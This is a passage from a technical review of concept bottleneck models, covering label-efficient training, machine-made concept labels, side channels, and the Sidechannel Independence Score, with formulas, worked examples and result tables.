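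They reduced the number of training images but kept all the concept labels for the images that remained. The hybrids were generally more accurate than both a plain CBM and an ordinary network, on birds and on artificial drawings of pairs of shapes. In the drawings, the target was which two shapes appeared, and the concepts were properties such as colour and size that usually went with particular pairs. When the concepts had no relation to the target, the hybrids were no less accurate than the ordinary network. So concept labels can make up for some missing images, but this doesn't show that a model can be trained well with few concept labels.

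Opsahl and Antun also developed an attack that raises doubts about soft bottlenecks. It makes many tiny changes to an image's pixels, each meant to make the correct class less likely. At every step, it checks which concept scores are close to the boundary between "absent" and "present". If a pixel change would push one of these scores towards the boundary, the attack shrinks or partly reverses that change. It succeeds when the predicted class changes but all the concepts keep their original values.

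The new attack succeeded on 57.4% of the test bird photographs that a plain CBM had classified correctly, compared with 16.2% for a standard attack that wasn't designed to preserve the concepts. On the drawings, the new attack succeeded on 26.6% to 35.5% of images, only about four points more than the standard one. In each successful case, the user would see the same concepts and an image that looked the same, but a different answer.

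The attack keeps each concept's yes-or-no value fixed but can change the score behind it. It could not succeed against a hard CBM, because $g$ would receive the same ones and zeros and return the same class. The attack therefore shows how much the exact scores can matter in a soft CBM, which is a concern for any label-saving method that relies on soft scores or embeddings. Opsahl and Antun did not attack their hybrids, whose skip connections offer another way to change the class without changing a concept.

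### Concept labels made by other models

Other models can also produce the concept labels. Usually, a language model first lists concepts that might help recognise each class. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, then labels each training image for the presence of each concept. Some methods use a similarity score between the image and a phrase such as "a pointed bill". Others ask the model directly whether the concept is present, or use a detector that also locates it. The CBM then trains on these labels as if people had made them.

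Label-free CBMs work well for some subjects and badly for others. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a label-free CBM identified 74.3% of bird species, more than their own model did with five labelled photographs per species. But it identified only 41.9% of white blood cells, compared with 99.1% for their model with one labelled cell per class. Hu and colleagues suggest that five class names gave the language model too little information to build a useful concept list.

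Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined the quality of machine-made labels in three designs on three datasets. They gave every design the same concepts the human annotators had used, so a bad concept list could not explain any differences in the labels. The machine-made labels still sometimes differed considerably from the human ones.

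They also measured leakage. They ranked the concepts by how closely their true values were related to the target, and started with the least related ones. They compared how well a classifier could predict the target from those concepts' true values with how well it could from the model's scores for them. If the scores did better, they contained information about the target that the true values did not.

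Debole and colleagues found that many models gave correct answers from poor concepts, and that accurate concept predictions did not reliably mean good concepts by the study's other measures. In one of their illustrations, a classifier wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to decide that a celebrity is male. Because the answer may still be right, a developer who checks only the final accuracy would not notice that the explanation is false.

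A small number of human labels can correct some of these mistakes. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, use the vision-language model only to measure how similar images are. Experts label the concepts in a few images, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads those labels to the rest. The influence of a labelled image shrinks with distance according to

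$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the vision-language model's representations of two images, and $\rho$ determines how far the influence reaches. The idea resembles the neighbours' pseudo-labels of Hu and colleagues, and like the concept teachers for fraud, it turns a small set of expert labels into a large one. But a Gaussian process also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high for images far from any labelled one. The system can use this to choose which concepts an expert should label next.

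When experts labelled as little as 1% of the data, this method predicted concepts more accurately than models that used only machine-made labels, and its probabilities were better calibrated. Calibrated concept scores would also help a Sidecar CBM, because its switch depends on them.

Models can even supply the concepts themselves. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a method that names patterns in a network's activations. A model then marks where each named concept is present in grids of 25 images, which produces a partly labelled training set. The method doesn't use the patterns themselves as a bottleneck, because it is hard to verify that a pattern represents the concept it is named after.

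### When the bottleneck is enough

None of these methods can remove the limit that an incomplete concept list puts on a strict bottleneck. If $f$ predicts every concept perfectly and passes on only hard values, the best accuracy that $g$ can reach is

$$A_{\max} = \sum_c p(c)\, \max_y\, p(y \mid c)$$

The best $g$ can do is predict the most common class for each combination of concept values $c$. If there are 50 equally common animal species, each with a fixed concept vector, five yes-or-no concepts allow at most 32 different vectors, so $g$ can predict at most 32 species and be right at most 64% of the time. Better pseudo-labels help $f$ approach this limit but can't raise it. A model that exceeds it must get information about the species from somewhere else.

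Nine concepts allow 512 vectors, more than enough to give each species its own. But if two species differ in only one concept, a single wrong prediction is enough to mistake one for the other. This may partly explain why the independent CBM did so badly with a tenth of the animal concepts. Extra concepts can make up for such mistakes even when they aren't needed to give each species its own vector.

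Before choosing a design, a developer can estimate how much the concept list limits accuracy by training a classifier on the true concept values of the labelled examples and comparing its accuracy with that of an ordinary network. If the two are about equally accurate, the list is probably good enough and the main problem is a shortage of labelled examples. Pseudo-labels or a few expert labels might then make a direct path unnecessary, provided the labelled images are similar enough to the rest.

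The concept values in this test must describe individual images. A classifier that Opsahl and Antun trained on the species-wide bird concepts was right 100% of the time, far more often than the classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues gave the annotations of individual photographs. A developer who saw only the first result would conclude that the concepts were complete.

If the list is too short, the developer can add concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) automates this by training a black box and a bottleneck on the same features. In each round, it finds inputs where the two disagree and adds the concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's mistakes. Across six image and two text datasets, the bottleneck's accuracy stayed close to the black box's, and it used fewer concepts than other methods that need no human labels. But the candidate concepts come from an unsupervised search, so people may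 still have to work out what they mean.

Some diagnostic cues may be hard to put into words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of clinical concepts may miss subtle signs that doctors use. A strict bottleneck then loses accuracy no matter how many images the experts label. The missing information can reach the answer only through leakage, a skip connection or a direct head.

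## Concept models with a side channel, and how to measure reliance on it

A side channel gives a concept bottleneck model information that its concept list leaves out. It passes unnamed values from the input to the target model, which combines them with the concepts to make a single prediction. The model still produces concept scores for every input, and its accuracy can match an ordinary network's, but the scores may account for only a small part of the prediction. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even when the concepts were enough to solve the task.

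### Mixing and switching

The Sidecar CBM can also bypass its concepts, but its switch picks one path for each input, so an answer shown with concepts comes from those concepts alone. A model with a side channel instead computes every answer as $g(c, z)$, where $c$ stands for the concept scores and $z$ for the values in the side channel. For a clear three, the target model might receive "is a three" along with 20 unnamed numbers. The concept scores look the same whether those numbers had no effect or produced the answer alone. The advantage of this design is that users see concepts for every input and can correct them.

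The simplest design is the concept residual model, also called a hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled neurons next to the concept scores. One example is the bird model that Espinosa Zarlenga trained with 500 extra neurons. The usual loss does not determine what these neurons represent, so they can encode concepts missing from the list, copies of the listed concepts, or the species itself.

A concept embedding model puts the side channel inside the concepts. As *Concept Embedding Models* describes, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept $j$, $v_j^+$ for "present" and $v_j^-$ for "absent", and a score $p_j$ for how likely the concept is. The target model receives the mixture

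$$v_j = p_j\, v_j^+ + (1-p_j)\, v_j^-$$

If "black wings" has a score of 0.1, the mixture is one tenth $v_j^+$ and nine tenths $v_j^-$. If an expert sees black wings and sets the score to 1, the target model receives $v_j^+$ instead. Training replaces some scores with the true values at random, so the target model learns to respond to these corrections. But both vectors come from the image, so two birds that both score 1 for black wings can still have different vectors, and the target model can use the difference.

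A post-hoc CBM with a residual scores each class twice and adds the two scores. One predictor, often linear, uses the concepts, and the other, the residual, uses the original network's activations. If the concepts contribute 0.8 in favour of melanoma and the residual contributes 1.5 against it, the model predicts no melanoma, although someone reading the concepts would expect the opposite. A display could at least show how large the residual was. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the version with a residual was nine percentage points more accurate on the bird photographs with a ResNet than the version without one, so the two must have given different answers for at least 9% of the photographs.

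### What happens when someone corrects a concept

If the side channel already encodes the species, the target model has little reason to react when a person changes "black wings". Espinosa Zarlenga found that hybrids with small side channels responded well to corrections, while some with large ones hardly responded at all. He solved this by adding a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \sum_i L_Y\big(g(c_i, z_i),\, y_i\big)$$

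Here $c_i$ contains the true concepts and $z_i$ the side channel's values for the same image. The term trains the target model to predict well after a person has corrected every concept. With enough weight on this term, correcting its concepts improved even the hybrid with 500 extra neurons.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the target models by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights. The hybrid's list shared an average of 4.31 inputs with an independent CBM's list. Two independent CBMs with different random starting weights shared 4.45 with each other, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.01 with an independent CBM. He takes this as a sign that a well-trained hybrid uses concepts much as a strict bottleneck does. But the lists leave out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights, which seems to be large, because the hybrid was about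 26 points more accurate than the independent CBM and their answers therefore differed for at least a quarter of the photographs.

A correction can also leave the side channel out of step with the concepts. Suppose a model misses a duck's webbed feet, and its side channel contains values typical of a bird without them. When a person corrects the concept, the target model receives "webbed feet" together with unnamed values that still fit some other bird. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the correction update the side channel too. Their model learns how concepts and unnamed variables vary together. With one of each, correcting the concept's raw score from $\mu_c$ to $s$ changes the expected raw score of the unnamed variable from $\mu_r$ to

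$$\mu_r + \frac{\sigma_{cr}}{\sigma_c^2}\,(s - \mu_c)$$

where $\sigma_{cr}$ is their covariance and $\sigma_c^2$ is the concept's variance. If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the concept's score from −1 to 2 raises the unnamed variable's by 1.5. If that score was −0.5, it becomes 1.0, which corresponds to a rise in probability from 38% to 73%. Marcou and colleagues report better accuracy than competing concept models when the concept list is short, with corrections still effective. The user can't see what the unnamed variable means, though, so part of the correction's effect remains unexplained.

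### Measuring the missing information

Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict bird species from a concept embedding model's visible scores alone, to see how much of the model's accuracy those scores could support. The classifier was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the model itself. The gap grew from 7 points to 15 when the researchers used the concept labels of individual photographs instead of species-wide ones. Classifiers given the model's embeddings matched its accuracy or came within two points of it, so the information missing from the scores was in the embeddings.

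They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user would often have seen a different predicted species with almost the same score for that concept.

An earlier measure asks how much of the relevant information the concepts contain. Havasi and colleagues built a CBM with a side channel of yes-or-no variables, 20 for hospital records and 100 for birds, that users can turn off. A small extra network then guesses the unnamed variables from the concepts, so they add nothing new about the input. The completeness score is

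$$C = \frac{I(y;\, c)}{I(y;\, c, x)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is 1 when the input adds nothing to what the concepts reveal about the target.

When Havasi and colleagues trained with only some of the concepts, the side channel restored the missing accuracy. Turning it off lowered accuracy to that of a model without one. On the bird data, the completeness score reached 1 before accuracy with the true concepts peaked. The researchers explain that some concepts help identify a species but may be invisible in the photograph, such as the colour of a hidden belly. The input can't supply that information either, so leaving such concepts out doesn't lower the score.

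Completeness is useful for deciding whether a concept list is long enough. But a model can have a complete list and still ignore it.

### Default mode and bottleneck mode

Debot and Marra measure use of the side channel directly, by comparing a model's predictions with and without it. They describe all three designs above with one formula, in which the model predicts concepts and side-channel values separately from the input and then predicts the target from both:

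$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, z)$$

The sum covers all possible values of $c$ and $z$. If a model computes just one value of each per input, as a concept residual model does, only one term remains. This is the model's default mode. In bottleneck mode, the side channel follows the same distribution for every input:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\; p(z)\; p(y \mid c, z)$$

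The only change is replacing $p(z \mid x)$ with $p(z)$, so the side channel no longer carries information about the particular input. For a concept residual model, Debot and Marra use either the average side-channel vector from the training data or a fixed vector learned during training.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes predict the same class:

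$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i = \bar y_i\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the default prediction, $\bar y_i$ is the bottleneck prediction, and the term in the sum is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A score of 60% means disabling the side channel changes 40% of the predictions.

To estimate the uncertainty of a measured score, Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that a share measured on $n$ random examples is wrong by $\varepsilon$ or more to at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For a score of 60% on 1,000 examples, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the limit to 0.05 gives

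$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

so the interval runs from 55.7% to 64.3%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,600 examples.

### When complete concepts are not enough

A model may need its side channel even if the concepts determine the target, because its target model may be too simple to combine them. Debot and Marra illustrate this with exclusive or, where the target is true if exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear target model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, can't compute this from the two concepts. But a side channel can supply two ready-made combinations:

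| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Target | $z_1$: only $c_1$ is true | $z_2$: only $c_2$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear model now only has to compute $z_1 + z_2$, and it is right every time. The completeness score is 1, since $c_1$ and $c_2$ determine the target. But bottleneck mode replaces $z_1$ and $z_2$ with their averages, which are both 0.25 if the four cases are equally common. The total is then 0.5 for every input, so the model always gives the same answer and SIS is 50%.

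A linear model that used the concepts more could do better in bottleneck mode, but no linear model gets more than three of the four cases right. A linear model with perfect default predictions therefore has an SIS of at most 75%.

Replacing the linear model with a neural network removes the need for a side channel here, but then users can't easily see how the concepts lead to the answer. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish whether the values behind a prediction have a human meaning from whether a person can follow the calculation. People often call both properties interpretability, but a linear model with an unnamed side channel may have only the second. The Sidecar CBM's target model has a hidden layer of 128 neurons, so it could learn the exclusive-or function from the concepts alone.

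### CelebA and MNIST-Addition

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The targets were whether a person was male, young and attractive, and the concepts were the remaining attributes, such as blond hair, which don't fully determine the targets. In MNIST-Addition, the model predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify both digits, so they fully determine the sum. Debot and Marra used hard concept values and kept the target loss from changing the concept predictions, so leakage is an unlikely explanation for the results.

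Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both datasets. Concept residual and concept embedding models relied on their side channels even for MNIST-Addition, although their neural target models could have learned to add the digits. This makes sense because the usual loss is the same whether a correct sum comes from the concepts or the side channel.

The remedy is to penalise differences between the two modes:

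$$L = L_Y + \alpha\, L_C + \beta\, D\big(p(y \mid x),\, \bar p(y \mid x)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are, and a larger $\beta$ puts more pressure on the model to work without its side channel. On MNIST-Addition, this let the models with neural target models reach high accuracy without relying on the side channel. The three designs with more readable target models could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. One of them uses its side channel to choose a logic rule from a learned set. It reached nearly perfect accuracy and SIS after Debot and Marra gave it better rules, taken from decision trees, and let it apply all of them in bottleneck mode.

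On CelebA, the concepts leave out relevant information, so developers who use the penalty must trade accuracy for independence from the side channel. The loss of accuracy was sometimes small. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Several of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed neurons in the version without the penalty, but to concepts such as grey hair in the version with it. The penalty also made corrections more effective, and it raised SIS more than randomly disabling the side channel during training did.

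However, the comparison may exaggerate the penalty's effect. In bottleneck mode, models trained with the penalty used a learned vector, while the others received an average of many side-channel vectors. That average may be unlike any input their target models received in training, so some predictions may have changed because the input was unfamiliar. Another test could give each image the side-channel vector of a different, random image, which would at least be realistic.

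Removing a side channel entirely can lower performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that represents text as a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual for whatever is left over. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, a version without the residual scored about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version with it. Concepts accounted for 100% of the representation in the version without the residual, but only because the representation had no other component. The developers kept the residual.

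### Agreement without dependence

A high SIS doesn't guarantee that the default prediction comes from the concepts. Suppose a neural target model learns to use the concepts when it receives the fixed vector of bottleneck mode, and to use only the side channel otherwise. If it computes the right sum for every pair of digits in both cases, SIS is 100% and the penalty is close to zero, even though no default prediction uses the concepts. The bottleneck mode is then a surrogate explainer that shares the model's weights, and SIS measures its fidelity.

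Correcting concepts in default mode would expose such a model, because its answers wouldn't change. Corrections became more effective in Debot and Marra's penalised models, so those models probably did not work this way. A developer should still report both SIS and the effect of corrections, because neither is enough alone. A model can respond strongly to corrections and still take a lot of other information from its side channel.

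### The score applied to the Sidecar CBM

Debot and Marra did not test the Sidecar CBM, but their score carries over easily if bottleneck mode means keeping the switch open for every input. Let $\phi$ be the coverage and $q$ the share of the remaining inputs for which $g$ and the direct head predict the same class. Then

$$\text{SIS} = \phi + (1-\phi)\, q$$

The two modes are identical on inputs where the switch is already open, so those inputs always count as agreement. On the other inputs, the Sidecar CBM has already computed its concepts and its direct prediction, so a developer only has to run $g$ and count the matches. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about 1.4 points.

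Lockhart and colleagues did not report these matches, but their accuracy figures narrow down the possible range. Let $A$ be the Sidecar CBM's accuracy and $B$ its accuracy in bottleneck mode. The targets have only two classes, so two wrong answers always match. This gives

$$A + B - 1 \;\le\; \text{SIS} \;\le\; 1 - |A - B|$$

The lower limit applies when the two modes are never wrong on the same input, and the upper limit when their mistakes overlap as much as possible. The standard CBM's accuracy can stand in for $B$, although it comes from a separately trained network. With three quarters of the concept labels missing, the results are:

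| Dataset | Coverage | Standard CBM | Sidecar CBM | Estimated SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, odd or even | 0.1% | 93.9% | 98.6% | 93% to 95% |
| Clothing, indoor or outdoor | 0.2% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 86% to 89% |
| Photographs, living or not | 0.5% | 50.4% | 95.5% | 46% to 55% |

The three models look equally bad by coverage, because each explains almost nothing, but their estimated SIS differs greatly. On the digits, the concept path would usually have given the same answer, so the switch was probably much too strict. Opening it for every image would have given every image a concept explanation and lowered accuracy by about five points. On the photographs of animals and vehicles, opening the switch for every image would have changed about half the answers and lowered accuracy by about 45 points.

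An SIS near 50% also doesn't show that the concepts determined half the answers. Two unrelated predictors would agree about half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question, but much less often when choosing among 200 bird species. SIS also depends on how bottleneck mode is defined. One could leave the switch unchanged, since it depends only on the concept scores, and replace the direct head's output with its average over the training photographs. Six of the ten classes are animals, so this average would favour "living", and the model would give that answer whenever the switch was closed. SIS would then be about 60%, even though the concepts determined only one answer in 200.

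For the Sidecar CBM, coverage remains the right measure of how many answers come from the concepts. When the switch is closed, the direct head makes the prediction and the user gets no explanation, even if the concept path agrees. SIS is more useful for deciding whether to lower the threshold. But it doesn't show whether the extra explanations would be correct, since the two paths can agree on "odd" even when the concept model has misread the digit.
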